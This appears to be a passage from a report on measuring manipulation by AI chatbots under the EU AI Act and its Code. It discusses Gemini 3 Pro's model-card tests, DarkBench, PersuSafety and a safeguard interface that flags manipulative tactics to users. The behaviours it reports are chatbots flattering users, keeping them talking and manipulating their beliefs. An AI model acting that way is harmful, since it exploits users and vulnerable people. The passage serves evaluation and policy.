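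Akbulut and colleagues describe both the Act and the Code as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That description fits the Act's ban better than the Code, which also covers a model's capabilities. They argue that developers should measure manipulative behaviour as well as its results, partly because developers can observe the behaviour before release. Google used their methods to produce the manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, a public summary of the model and its tests.

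Many other tests involve no human participants. DarkBench, for instance, checks whether models flatter users or try to keep them talking, and PersuSafety checks whether they refuse unethical persuasion tasks. These tests are easy to repeat for each new model, but they can't measure whether a tactic works on people. Shen and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how much conversations change users' beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) builds on their work to test a possible safeguard, an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics to the user during the conversation.

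Google's test covered single text conversations about policies, funds and supplements. Akbulut and colleagues note that it left out companionship, romance, mental health, voice and video, and highly personalised or subliminal techniques aimed at vulnerable people. The ban is most likely to matter in these uses, and a good result on the choice between two funds is little evidence about a chatbot that talks every night to someone with depression.
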